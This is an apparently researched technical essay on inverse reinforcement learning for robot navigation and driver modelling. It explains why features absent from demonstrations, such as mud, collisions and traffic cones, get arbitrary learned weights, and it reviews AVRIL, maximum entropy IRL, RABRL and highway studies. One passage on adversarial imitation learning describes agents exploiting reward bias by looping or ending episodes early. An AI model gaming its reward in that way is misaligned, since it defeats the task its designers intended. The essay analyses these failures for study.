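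Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL) is a clear example. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for settings such as medicine, where there are only records of past decisions and nobody may experiment. AVRIL trains two networks together. One gives a mean and a variance for the reward, and the other gives Q-values, the long-run value of each action in each state. The objective adds up three terms over the demonstrated transitions:

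- the log-probability of the demonstrated action, which is higher when its Q-value exceeds those of the other actions in that state;
- a penalty for moving the reward distribution away from a prior with mean zero and variance one;
- the log-probability, under the reward distribution, of the reward that the Q-values imply, Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′).

In the ten drives on A, the first term lowers the Q-value of turning towards the grass at the gate, because it compares the demonstrated action with its alternatives. Only the third term could pass this on to the reward of grass, and that would need a transition onto grass, which the data do not contain. So a robot that imitates the person at the same gate will keep off the grass, but the learned reward gives no information about grass on another map. The prior doesn't act on grass either, because the second term also skips it. In a version with a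 separate entry for each state, the mean and variance for grass would both keep their initial values. With networks, they change depending on what the demonstrated states have in common with grass.

Chan and van der Schaar rightly say that one attraction of the Bayesian approach is that it can show where there are no demonstrations and nothing can be concluded, but AVRIL never trains its variance in those places. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), who propose a competing method in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that AVRIL updates its reward estimates only at states that appear in the demonstrations. They argue that working from demonstrations alone largely gives up a crucial advantage of IRL over copying actions, the ability to use knowledge of the environment to infer rewards away from the demonstrated path.

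For a fairer comparison, Bajgar and colleagues built a version of AVRIL that is given the environment's dynamics and evaluates the second and third terms at every state and action. This restores the missing link between the low Q-value and the reward of grass, but their small test showed that leaving out states is not AVRIL's only problem. The test used a grid of nine cells, in which five demonstrations went round a hazard worth −30 to reach a goal worth 100. The reward estimates stayed centred near zero in almost every cell. In five cells the standard deviation was below 0.2, whereas a slower sampling method put it between 40 and 64. The result also depended heavily on the weight given to the third term. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.5 removed nearly all the uncertainty, and lowering it to 0.1 essentially gave back the prior.

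Restricting the calculation to part of the map does less harm when cells share features. Wang, Dhiman and Atanasov (2020), in *Learning Navigation Costs from Demonstration in Partially Observable Environments*, compute gradients only over the promising states that a path-planning search has reached, and assume random behaviour elsewhere. As in *TravSUITE*, a cell off the planned paths gets no gradient of its own. But the simpler of their cost models has just two parameters, a small cost for free cells and a large one for obstacles, so one obstacle near one demonstration is enough to train the cost of obstacles everywhere. Similarly, leaving out a patch of grass in a far corner matters little if there is also grass beside the road. The approximation fails for features that demonstrators keep well away from, which may be the most dangerous ones.

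### Cost maps with gaps

This problem occurs in real driving data when a neural network assigns a cost to every cell around a vehicle. Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016, *Watch This*) trained such a network on more than 25,000 short stretches of driving, recorded by 13 people in a modified golf cart on the footpaths and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes. For each cell of a 25-metre square, the error signal is the demonstrated number of visits minus the expected number. During training, the planner starts and finishes where the driver did, so its expected visits cluster around the driver's path. Both numbers are zero or close to it in most of the square, so the network extrapolates the cost there from other cells.

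In a follow-up paper, *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016) explain that the network never forms features for terrain that neither the drivers nor the planner visited, so the maps contain noise and artificial obstacles. They also found that all the learned maps showed extra obstacles from about 13 metres away, which was the length of the demonstrations. Beyond that distance the planner still visited cells, but the drivers' recordings had ended. Those cells had a positive expected count and a demonstrated count of zero, as if the drivers had avoided them, so training raised their cost.

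Their remedy was to train the network first to reproduce a hand-written cost map, which supplies an error signal for every cell, and only then to apply IRL. This modestly improved the prediction of human driving: the average distance between predicted and actual paths, by a standard measure, fell from 0.218 to 0.182, compared with 0.286 for the hand-written map alone. In the examples shown, the network also learned that slopes are passable and stairs are not, both of which the hand-written rules got wrong. So the drivers' avoidance of stairs left a usable signal. Where there is no such signal, pretraining replaces a random initial cost with one chosen by the engineer. The false obstacles at 13 metres remained after this training.

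*Spatiotemporal Costmap Inference for MPC via Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) learns cost maps for planning natural-looking driving in traffic, and it addresses false rewards in unvisited cells more directly. It adds a "zeroing" loss that pulls the reward towards zero only in cells where the demonstrated and expected visits are both zero. Cells that the planner visits and the drivers avoid keep their ordinary gradient, so the loss does not interfere with learning from avoidance. The loss removes false rewards caused by extrapolation, but zero is no more neutral here than it was for the mud weight.

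To tell the cases apart, one needs both counts and has to know how the program computes the expected one:

| Case | Demonstrated count | Expected count | What the data determine | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent feature | 0 | 0 under any weights | Nothing | The robot acts on the initial weight |
| Avoided feature | 0 | Positive, shrinking towards 0 | That the alternative was better, and a lower bound on by how much | The size of the penalty comes from λ or the stopping time |
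| Inseparable features | Equal, if on the same scale | Equal, rising and falling together | The sum of their weights | The penalty falls on the wrong feature once they occur apart |
| Avoided feature, expected count taken only from demonstrated states | 0 | Computed as 0 | As for any avoided feature, but the weight never receives it | The robot treats the feature as if it had been absent |

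## What visit counts can and cannot say about value

Researchers often describe the demonstrated counts as a direct record of what the demonstrator values. In *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2015) write that the counts show which features an expert visits often, and so implicitly reveal the expert's preferences. Ellis and colleagues use stronger terms for an earlier terrain-learning method that they build on, writing that it gives high rewards to the features the demonstrator visits most and so implicitly assumes that these are better than the rest.

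This feature-count assumption is that frequently visited features are good, rarely visited features are worse, and features that are never visited are neutral, so giving them a weight of zero does no harm. Maximum entropy IRL does not need the first two of these premises, as long as its model of the demonstrator's options is right. But it cannot correct the third if it is wrong, because the weight of an absent feature stays at whatever value the programmer set.

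### Preference and availability

How often a robot crosses a surface depends on the driver's preferences and on the routes available. Suppose every route from the gate crosses five cells of gravel. The gravel count will be high whether the driver likes gravel or hates it, so the program learns nothing about gravel. It learned nothing about the concrete slab outside the gate for the same reason.

Availability can even give the less preferred surface the higher count. Suppose every route starts with those five cells of gravel and ends with two more cells, which are asphalt on one route and gravel on the other. A person who takes the asphalt ending nine times out of ten crosses an average of 5.2 cells of gravel and 1.8 of asphalt per drive. Starting from zero, training finishes with weights of 0.55 for asphalt and −0.55 for gravel. Gravel correctly gets the lower weight despite having almost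 three times the count, because the person usually avoided it when there was a choice.

In Abbeel and Ng's highway simulation, the car was in collision 6% of the time in two demonstrations, but for different reasons. In one, the driver kept to the right-hand verge and came back onto the road to hit cars. In the other, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the traffic, hitting any car in the way. The learned weight for a collision was 0.108 after the deliberate crashes and 0.009 after the incidental ones. In a third demonstration, the driver hit as many cars as possible. The car was in collision only 12% of the time and in each of the two busiest lanes about 47% of the time, yet a collision had at least four times the weight of either lane.

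A count of zero is no more informative by itself. None of the five demonstrations used the left-hand verge, although the driver could have steered onto it at any time. The verge's weight was negative in all five, but varied about a thousandfold, from −0.0001 to −0.11. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does not maximise a likelihood, but it too subtracts one count from another. In its simpler version, the weight vector is the demonstrated counts minus a mixture of the counts of the policies tried so far. The verge gets a large penalty only if those policies used it a lot.

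### Where subtracting the expected count fails

Defenders of maximum entropy IRL can therefore answer the charge that it confuses how often a feature is visited with how good it is. The gradient that Ziebart and colleagues derived is the demonstrated count minus the expected count, and the expected count already reflects what is available on the map, so the algorithm never treats a raw count as evidence. This reply is good only if the model gives the demonstrator the same options that the demonstrator really had.

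In the two-route example, route A has three cells of asphalt and route B has two of grass. Suppose the person has no preference between them, but a locked gate closes B on eight of the ten days. On the other two days, the person takes each route once. The log contains nine drives on A and one on B, the same as before. If the program's map shows both routes open every day, training ends with weights of 0.507 for asphalt and −0.338 for grass, and the robot will avoid grass elsewhere only because the gate was locked. If the map includes the closures, the eight forced drives contribute no gradient, the gradients from the other two cancel, and both weights stay at zero.

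The fit doesn't reveal the mistake, because the average log-likelihood with the wrong map is −0.325, the same as when the person really did prefer A. More drives under the same conditions would only make the false preference look better established. A person who has never heard of route B, or whose trailer is too wide for it, would produce a similar log.

Chance can also distort the comparison. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for programs that learn from people, includes one called RiskyPath. The agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe path through an intermediate state, or try a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a state worth −100 the other half. A sensible expert always takes the safe path.

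The original trajectory model is risk-seeking, as the first section explained. Even with the correct rewards, it predicts a lucky shortcut on one trip in three and an unlucky one almost never. The expert passes through the intermediate state on every trip, but the model predicts this on only two trips in three, so the gradient raises that state's reward. Yet the expert visits the state only because it is on the safe path to the goal. Maximum causal entropy IRL avoids this error and predicts the safe path almost every time.

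The approximations described in the previous section, which compute expected counts only near the demonstrations, can break the subtraction too.

### Why zero is not a neutral weight

Zero can be neutral only if the learned weights have a fixed level to compare it with, and often they do not. Suppose every cell has exactly one terrain and all routes on the training map have n cells. Adding a constant k to the weights of both asphalt and grass adds nk to the reward of every route, which leaves the likelihood unchanged, as the section on absent features showed. The demonstrations can therefore determine how much better asphalt is than grass, but not whether either has a positive reward.

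The three pairs of weights below differ only by such a constant. Under each pair, replacing a grass cell with an asphalt cell makes a route about 2.2 times as probable, so all three fit any demonstrations on this map equally well. Mud does not appear on the map, and its weight is always zero. The last two columns give the probability that the model picks three cells of mud over three cells of a familiar terrain.

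| Asphalt | Grass | Rank of mud | Mud chosen over grass | Mud chosen over asphalt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.3 | Middle | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | Last | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| −0.5 | −1.3 | First | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The constant k causes problems because it is not added to the mud weight. If it were, the robot's choices between routes of equal length would not change on any map.

In practice the optimiser returns one of these rows or something between them. The asphalt and grass counts add up to n on every route, so their gradients are equal and opposite. Weights that start at zero therefore keep a sum of zero, and a difference of 0.8 comes out as 0.4 for asphalt and −0.4 for grass, with mud exactly halfway at 0. With ten familiar terrains, the unseen one would again get the average of their weights. It would always rank above the worst terrain that the person knew and avoided, even though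 it could be more dangerous. Ellis and colleagues found much the same order in their maximum entropy baseline, which had weights of 0.567 for asphalt, 0 for the unseen mud and −0.304 for grass.

Observing the demonstrator in more environments does not always determine the overall level of the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers two agents that share a reward but face different transition probabilities or discount rates. If the two settings differ in a suitable way, the agents' behaviour determines the reward up to an added constant. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), observing expert policies alone cannot determine that constant. The constant is harmless in both papers because it applies to every state, but it is no longer harmless when a program adds it only to the states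 it has data on and leaves the others at zero.

When routes differ in length, they determine the level of the rewards, because adding a constant to every cell's reward favours longer routes if the constant is positive and shorter ones if it is negative. Training in the yard could therefore settle at −0.41 and −1.59. Ziebart and colleagues also estimated a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, which was possible only because routes in Pittsburgh contain different numbers of segments.

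In these cases, the end of the trip serves as zero. Ziebart and colleagues represent the destination as an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where it receives no further penalties. A weight of −0.41 for asphalt therefore means that crossing one more cell of asphalt is 0.41 worse than having already arrived. Zero has a definite meaning on this scale, but it is not a neutral weight for mud, because it means that crossing mud carries no penalty. Planning for the worst plausible reward also requires someone to choose such a reference point.

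### The zero at the end of an episode

An unexamined default reward of zero has caused well-documented problems in adversarial imitation learning, a family of methods inspired by maximum entropy IRL. The best-known method, GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's. It rewards the learner for steps that the discriminator misclassifies as the expert's. Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert. Two popular rewards are −ln(1 − D), which is never negative, and ln D, which is never positive. With either formula, most programs stop adding rewards when the episode ends, which gives the ended state a reward of zero for ever.

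Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that an agent puts off finishing a task when every step has a positive reward, because finishing means giving up future reward. If every step has a negative reward instead, the agent can avoid further negative reward by ending the episode, whether or not the task is done.

Their smallest example has two states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A learner could instead go from the second state back to the first once, then return to the second and go on to the goal. After the discriminator has trained on that detour, the positive formula gives a reward of 0.69 for the step from the first state to the second, about 0 for the step back, which the expert never makes, and 1.10 for the step to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's path earns 1.78 and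 the path with the detour earns 2.44. So the agent can earn more reward by looping even when the discriminator identifies the bad step perfectly.

The same bias can make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that output D = 0.5 at every step, so the agent earned a constant reward of 0.69 for each step it stayed in the episode. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose true reward includes a bonus for surviving, this agent reached about a third of the expert's score. It used no demonstrations, yet it outperformed an agent trained to copy the expert's actions.

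Freire and colleagues built two tasks to detect the bias. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step is worth +1 in one task, so the agent should carry on, and −1 in the other, so it should end the episode early. Two of the three GAIL implementations they tested matched the expert when steps were worth +1 and did worse than random when steps were worth −1. The third succeeded when steps were worth −1 and failed when they were worth +1. A user who tried only the task on which an implementation succeeded could have thought it worked.

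Researchers disagree about whether a reward that can take either sign is enough to fix both errors. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the errors survival bias and termination bias, and finds that such a reward is unbiased and can overcome both. Kostrikov and colleagues had earlier tested a reward of this type, ln D − ln(1 − D), and thought it insufficient. Early in training, the discriminator easily identifies the learner's steps, so most rewards are negative and agents commonly learn to end the episode early. Allowing both signs removes the built-in bias toward longer or shorter episodes, but the reward for the ended state is still not learned.

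Unlike mud, the ended state occurs in training. Every completed demonstration reaches it, and the program leaves it out only because no feature represents it. Kostrikov and colleagues added an indicator that is 1 in the ended state and 0 elsewhere, and extended the recorded trajectories past their ends so that the discriminator could learn a reward for being finished. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks as quickly as possible. With the positive formula and no indicator, the agent failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations, but it learned the tasks quickly once the indicator was added. Mud has no equivalent fix because the yard contains no record of it.

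### What feature matching guarantees

If the learned weights are this unreliable, it may seem odd that feature matching comes with a performance guarantee. The guarantee of Abbeel and Ng is sound, but it applies to a policy and not to the weights. Let w* be the true reward weights and μ the expected feature counts of a policy. If the learner's counts lie within a distance ε of the expert's, then

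|w*·(μ_learner − μ_expert)| ≤ |w*|·|μ_learner − μ_expert| ≤ |w*|·ε

The left-hand side is the difference in expected true reward between the two. The first inequality holds because a dot product is never larger than the product of the vectors' lengths (Cauchy–Schwarz).

The bound protects against unseen features as long as the robot stays where it trained and follows the matched policy. The mud count there is zero for both the expert and the learner, so mud adds nothing to the difference in value between them, even if its true weight is −1,000. Abbeel and Ng extend the guarantee to rewards that depend partly on properties missing from the feature list. The extra loss is then at most proportional to the largest error that those properties cause in any state.

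The bound can be very weak if the true weights are large. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2007) points out that it relies on the hidden assumption that the scale of the features is known. Scale matters a great deal in one of the paper's test problems, on sailing. Five of the six true weights lie between −1 and −4, and the sixth, for sailing into the wind, is −100,000. A learner whose count for that feature is 0.01 too high loses 1,000 units of reward, as much as it would lose from 250 extra units of the feature with the next largest penalty. The inequality still holds, but with a weight this large, even a small ε allows a large loss.

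The guarantee also stops holding when the robot uses the learned weights to make a new plan. In the two-route example with an unlocked gate, the matched policy takes route A with probability 0.9, and ε is zero. A planner that always chooses the route with the highest learned reward takes A every time. Its counts of 3 and 0 are at a distance of 0.36 from the demonstrated 2.7 and 0.2, so they don't match exactly even on the training map.

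The guarantee does not apply to the test map, which has three cells of grass on one route and three of mud on the other, because there are no expert counts there to match. With an initial mud weight of 0, the model takes the muddy route with probability 0.73. If the true weight is −1,000, it loses an average of about 2,200 in reward per trip to the mud, although the guaranteed loss on the training map was zero. Abbeel and Ng also calculate how many demonstrations are enough to reach a given ε. Collecting more demonstrations tightens the bound on the training map but does not change the loss on the test map.

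The problem can also appear when the map stays the same. In another task by Freire and colleagues, called InitShift, the agent goes left or right twice and ends at one of four places. The expert starts at the top and always goes to the best of the four, which is on the right. The learner starts one step down on the left, so it can reach only the two places on that side. The demonstrations don't show which of those two is better, because the expert's first move, to the right, rules out both and leaves each with a visit count of zero.

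### How far a learned reward transfers

Ng and Russell called the reward the most transferable definition of a task, in a passage that The Gradient quotes. This claim is still a standard motivation for IRL. Ellis and colleagues repeat it, even though the baseline in their paper ranks unseen mud above grass.

There is good evidence for their view. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a 128 by 128 grid, with one feature for each 16 by 16 block of cells. It came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations. A program that copied the expert's action in every cell the expert had visited, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations. Freire and colleagues found that copying actions often worked almost perfectly but did no better than chance on two tasks with large continuous state spaces. They conjecture that methods that learn a reward generalise better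 to new states because these methods are biased towards goal-directed behaviour.

The taxi study is perhaps the best case. Each destination makes a slightly different decision problem. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the same weights applied to every destination, and the weights they learned from some trips predicted the routes of other trips better than the rival methods did.

In all these cases, the learned reward transferred to new states or goals made up of familiar features. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* says that feature-based rewards can transfer between scenarios "with the same feature representation". That condition is necessary but not sufficient. The yard and a muddy field have the same feature representation, because mud was on the feature list from the start. The training data must also determine the difference in reward between the routes the robot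 will have to choose from, which is the test from the section on absent features.

Ng and Russell's claim is best read as being about the true reward. A complete description of what the driver cares about, including mud, would work in any yard. But Ng and Russell also showed that many rewards fit the same behaviour, and their claim gives no reason to expect that the one an IRL optimiser happens to reach will transfer well.

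Copying the driver's actions is no safer in mud, since a copied policy has no data about mud either. But a copied policy goes wrong once the robot is in the mud or close enough to see it. A planner maximizes total reward over the whole map, so if the arbitrary weight on mud is high enough, the robot will make a detour to get there.

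## Unseen mud and unseen crashes: what the learned rewards did

Ellis and colleagues tested a version of the mud problem in a 3-D simulation of a village with grass, asphalt and mud. Their robot was a Warthog, an off-road vehicle with a laser scanner and cameras. A person drove it around a part of the village that had no mud, keeping almost entirely to the asphalt to show a preference for roads. They trained three reward models on these demonstrations, then used each model to drive the robot on three trips through areas with mud. The robot made each trip five times per model, because mapping errors made the runs differ. The simulator supplied the terrain labels, so the robot never mistook mud for something else.

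The first model was the maximum entropy baseline. Training left its mud weight at zero, which ranks mud above grass. With this model, the robot spent 31% of its path in mud on the first trip, 17% on the second and 90% on the third. On the third trip, another model found a slightly shorter route that avoided mud completely.

The mud weight could have been something other than zero. The baseline method comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers. In a longer account of that work, *Robot navigation from human demonstration*, Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment (2019) drew the initial weights at random between −5 and 5. If the asphalt and grass weights still finished at 0.567 and −0.304, a mud weight drawn this way would exceed the grass weight in 53% of training runs. In 44% it would also exceed the asphalt weight, and the robot would leave a good road to drive through mud.

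Wigness and colleagues also encountered an absent feature on a real robot, a Clearpath Husky. They had used four demonstrations to teach it to drive along the edge of a road. The feature list included danger zones, which marked places suspected of containing explosives, but none of the demonstrations involved one. When they put a zone on the map, the robot planned a path straight through it. After two more demonstrations, in which a person drove around such zones, it planned around them. This was a single field session and they don't report the weights, but the failure is the one the gradient predicts.

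### Choosing among 64 reward functions

Ellis and colleagues proposed a remedy called risk averse Bayesian reward learning, or RABRL. Each terrain's weight can be only −2, −1, 0 or 1, so three terrains give 4³ = 64 possible weight vectors. For each vector, the program multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the demonstrations, then rescales the 64 products to sum to one. The result is a posterior, the probability of each vector given the demonstrations.

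The program next handles each terrain separately. For mud, it adds up the probabilities of all the vectors that give mud a weight of −2, then those that give it −1, and so on. The entropy of these four sums, divided by its maximum, is 0 if one value is certain and 1 if all four are equally probable. If this normalised entropy is at least 1 − ε, the program gives the terrain the lowest allowed weight, −2. Otherwise it uses the posterior mean. The designer chooses ε, which Ellis and colleagues set to 0.01.

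All this happens before the robot moves and produces a single set of weights that any ordinary planner can use. Inverse reward design, the method that inspired RABRL, has to plan with several reward functions while the robot is running.

Ellis and colleagues tried two priors. The first was uniform, except that it gave zero probability to the four vectors whose weights are all equal, because these are compatible with any demonstrations. The second, a Dirichlet prior, let the designer state in advance which terrains were preferable.

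| | Maximum entropy IRL | RABRL, uniform prior | RABRL, Dirichlet prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt weight | 0.567 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Grass weight | −0.304 | −0.258 | −0.687 |
| Mud weight | 0.000 | −0.687 | −1.253 |
| Path in mud, trip 1 | 31% | 21% | 6% |
| Path in mud, trip 2 | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Path in mud, trip 3 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Path length, trip 1 | 327 | 336 | 343 |
| Path length, trip 2 | 267 | 436 | 431 |
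| Path length, trip 3 | 465 | 455 | 493 |

Both versions of RABRL kept the robot out of the mud on two trips and reduced its exposure on the third. Avoiding the mud required a detour on the second trip, where the path with the uniform prior was 63% longer than the baseline's. Such a detour is worthwhile if the unfamiliar terrain is mud that traps the robot, but not if it is firm gravel, and RABRL can't distinguish the two.

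The Dirichlet version encountered statistically significantly less mud than the baseline on every trip, but path length differed significantly only on the second. Each test compared five runs of one version with five of the other between the same two points. The tests show that the result is repeatable on these three trips, but three trips in one simulated village are weak evidence about other places.

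### Where the penalty for mud came from

RABRL is designed to assign the worst weight to any feature that is too uncertain, but no terrain in this experiment reached the entropy threshold, which was 0.99 with ε at 0.01. Mud had the highest entropy, at 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the Dirichlet prior. Every weight in the two RABRL columns is therefore a posterior mean.

No demonstration could provide information about mud, so the mean of its weight has to come from another source. Ellis and colleagues did not publish the following calculation, but it can be reconstructed from the figures they report. If the prior were completely uniform, each of the four allowed values would keep a probability of one quarter after training, and the mud weight would be their average, −0.5.

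The exclusion of vectors with equal weights lowers this mean. The posterior was practically certain that asphalt had a weight of 1, so the only excluded vector that matters is the one with a weight of 1 for all three terrains. Fix asphalt at 1, and let a be the share of the likelihood that belongs to a grass weight of 1, with the other three grass weights sharing 1 − a. Each mud value would then have a total of 1 before rescaling, but a mud weight of 1 loses the share a, because the prior rules out that combination. Hence

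P(mud = 1) = (1 − a)/(4 − a)

P(mud = 0) = P(mud = −1) = P(mud = −2) = 1/(4 − a)

mean mud weight = −(2 + a)/(4 − a)

Setting the mean to the reported −0.687 gives a = 0.443. The probabilities are then 0.157 for a weight of 1 and 0.281 for each of the other weights. Their normalised entropy is 0.981, the same figure that Ellis and colleagues report, so a single fitted value of a reproduces both the mean and the entropy.

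Of the mud weight, −0.5 came from the list of allowed values and the other −0.187 came from excluding one vector. The demonstrations affected the mud weight only through a, which is about grass.

The exclusion also kept the safety rule from applying. With a uniform prior, the entropy of the mud weight would have been exactly 1, above the threshold, and the robot would have used −2. Ellis and colleagues removed a few uninformative vectors, which lowered the entropy slightly, to below the threshold, even though the demonstrations contained no information about mud.

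The grass weight is odd too. With a = 0.443, the posterior probability of a grass weight of 1 is 0.37, and the reported mean and entropy for grass fit if the other three values have about 0.21 each. The most probable weight for grass was therefore the same as for asphalt, even though the person had tried to stay off the grass. The maximum entropy likelihood should have favoured −2. The likelihood formula printed in the paper may be the reason. It multiplies each candidate's weights by the feature counts that the candidate itself predicts, and omits the division by Z(w). This favours weights that predict a high reward over weights that make the demonstrations probable. It would also explain why the posterior was so certain that asphalt had the highest allowed weight. The code may differ from the printed formula, however.

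This matters for mud because the robot often has to choose between mud and grass. If the posterior had put grass firmly at −2, a would have been close to 0 and the entropy for mud close to 1. The rule would then have applied and mud would also have had a weight of −2, so the robot would have had no reason to prefer familiar grass to unseen mud.

The result is just as sensitive to the choice of ε. Ellis and colleagues note that with the uniform prior, ε = 0.05 would have given both grass and mud a weight of −2. The entropies were 0.974 for grass and 0.981 for mud, so the rule would have penalized mud but not grass only for values of ε between about 0.019 and 0.026.

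The Dirichlet prior produced the best results, and the source of its mud penalty is clearer. The designer specified beforehand which terrains were preferable, and the mud weight of −1.253 reflects that. An engineer who knows enough about mud to put it into a prior could also have given the baseline a negative initial weight. The experiment is good evidence that a sensible mud weight keeps a robot out of mud, but much weaker evidence that the program can find such a weight by measuring its own uncertainty.

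### Drivers who never crash

Driving is a natural place to look for the same problem, because recordings of ordinary traffic contain millions of decisions but hardly any collisions. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, tested a type of driver model that researchers had proposed to help self-driving cars predict the people around them. They fitted a separate reward to each of 5,581 lane changes to the left from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways.

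The reward had four features. One measured the squared difference from the driver's preferred speed, one the closeness to a lane centre and one the closeness to the edge of the road. The fourth, for collision avoidance, was a smooth hill centred on each other car, with a standard deviation of 1.4 metres across the road and at least 15 metres along it. The shape of the hill was fixed, and training adjusted only the feature's weight.

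Training failed to converge for 2,302 of the lane changes. In nearly all of these, the optimiser seemed to be moving toward a reward that favoured deviating from the preferred speed. Siebinga and colleagues put each of the other 3,279 models back into the situation it was trained on and gave it the exact future movements of all the other cars.

| What happened | Models | Share | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
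| Changed lane | 1,318 | 40.2% | 100% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% | 0% |
| Stayed behind the car in front | 593 | 18.1% | 0% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% | 0% |

To find out why, Siebinga and colleagues watched a random selection of the simulated drives. Many of the models that crashed had learned from a driver who moved into a gap close to another car. This put the driver in the region covered by that car's hill, and because the hill's shape was fixed, only a low collision weight could explain the move. A model with that weight still did not change lane, because entering the gap would have slightly reduced its reward. Instead it approached the slower car ahead and hit it, because the penalty for a collision was too small to prevent this.

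A missing collision signal is therefore only part of the explanation. The collision feature is a hill with some height everywhere, so every demonstration contained some of it, and training on those demonstrations moved its weight in the wrong direction. That one weight had to cover both driving close to a car, which people do all the time, and driving into it, which nobody in the recordings did, so the close passes determined the learned reward for a crash.

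The lack of crashes also affected the likelihood. Siebinga and colleagues used an approximation by Levine and Koltun, which replaces the sum over all trajectories with the slope and curvature of the reward around the demonstrated one. Like the other local approximations, it leaves out trajectories far from the demonstration. The calculation therefore omitted the alternative that best explained the lane change, which was staying in lane and hitting the car ahead.

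An exact sum would not have helped much here, because the models planned only 0.2 seconds ahead. At the average speed in the data, 29.7 metres per second, a car covers about six metres in that time. The hill could respond to a car further away, but no plan was long enough to include the crash the driver was avoiding or the benefit of overtaking. Siebinga and colleagues left longer horizons for later work. They recommended replacing distance with measures that human drivers are known to respond to, such as the time left before a collision. They also doubted that more demonstrations would help much, because the problem was in the features.

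### Setting the collision weight by hand

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) avoided both of these limits in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each moment in recordings from a Los Angeles freeway, they generated and simulated about 30 possible five-second trajectories, covering different speeds and lanes. Some of these ended in a crash, so collision was an avoided feature, and training could have given it a negative weight.

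They fixed the weight at −10 instead because, they say, this modelled the drivers more accurately than a learned weight did, though they give no figures for the comparison. They measured accuracy by how close the model's three most probable trajectories came to where the driver actually ended up, so they chose the weight to improve imitation, not directly to improve safety.

The training settings suggest why a learned weight did worse. Huang and colleagues used 200 steps of Adam with a step size of 0.05, which can move a weight by roughly 10 at most, and only if the gradient stays strong. The gradient for an avoided feature weakens, and they also penalised large weights, so a learned collision weight would probably have stopped well short of −10. The model would then have given crashes a noticeable probability that no driver's behaviour supported. At −10, the trajectory with the highest collision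 count is about 22,000 times less probable than an otherwise equal one.

The simulated crashes also depend on how the other cars behave. When Huang and colleagues made the surrounding cars keep to their recorded paths whatever the modelled car did, the rewards fitted the training data slightly better but predicted new situations slightly worse. They suggest that some simulated trajectories then looked dangerous or ended in crashes that real drivers would have prevented by slowing down. A large fixed penalty can't correct for collisions that happen only in the simulator.

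Huang and colleagues used their rewards to rank a short list of plausible trajectories, and left for further work whether the rewards could train a driving policy with ordinary reinforcement learning. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this in *HAD-Gen*. They grouped drivers from German highway recordings into cautious, normal and aggressive, learned a reward for each group by maximum entropy IRL with sampled trajectories, and trained simulated drivers on those rewards. The ten features covered speed, comfort, position in the lane, the gaps to the cars in front and behind, and whether the neighbouring lanes were free, but none covered collisions or leaving the road.

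Their first attempt used offline reinforcement learning, which trains a driver on a fixed set of recordings without letting it try anything. The resulting drivers left the road in 97% to nearly 100% of cases. Wang and colleagues blame this mainly on the training method, which never lets the driver experience a mistake, and partly on the missing penalties. The learned weights may have made matters worse. In all three groups the weight on distance from the lane centre was positive, so drifting outwards increased the reward, and no term in the reward marked where the road ended.

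Other results in the same study show that the missing penalties can't be the whole cause. Drivers that copied recorded actions without using a reward also left the road in 49% to 65% of cases. When Wang and colleagues used the learned rewards to train many drivers together in a simulator, the best group left the road in only 2.1% of cases. It still collided in 6.9%, which is far from the human driving it was meant to reproduce.

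Siebinga and colleagues wondered whether training would have failed less often if each weight could only be a reward or only a penalty. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) imposes such a restriction. It fits its costs by maximum entropy IRL and keeps every weight at zero or above, so the system can't learn a reward for something the designer listed as a cost. The restriction doesn't help with a feature absent from the demonstrations. A penalty on large weights would still pull that feature's weight to zero, which is the most favourable value when no cost can be negative.

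*Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) supplies the missing signal during training by requiring the learned cost of an unsafe alternative to exceed that of the expert's motion by a margin. The margin depends on whether the alternative leads to a collision or leaves the road. Combining these terms with distance from the expert's path gave the lowest collision rate both in the original test and after transfer to real-world data. A stronger collision signal slightly increased the average distance from the human path, a trade-off between safety and imitation that was absent in the work of Huang and colleagues. In both cases, the engineers supplied the cost of a crash because the demonstrations don't contain it.

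### Traffic cones on a trail

An engineer can write a collision term because collisions are easy to foresee. Mud, and most of what a vehicle may meet off the road, is harder to list. *TravSUITE* reports a 2026 field test of a full-size all-terrain vehicle whose cost map came from about four hours of expert driving. The vehicle had to cover a snowy 1.4-kilometre course with traffic cones in its way, and the training data contained no cones.

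The network has no separate weight for cones, so it had to extrapolate from its training data. It predicts a range of possible penalties for every cell. The version that planned with the average penalty set it too low for the cones and drove at them. A second version averaged only the highest penalties in the range, and it steered around the cones into the grass.

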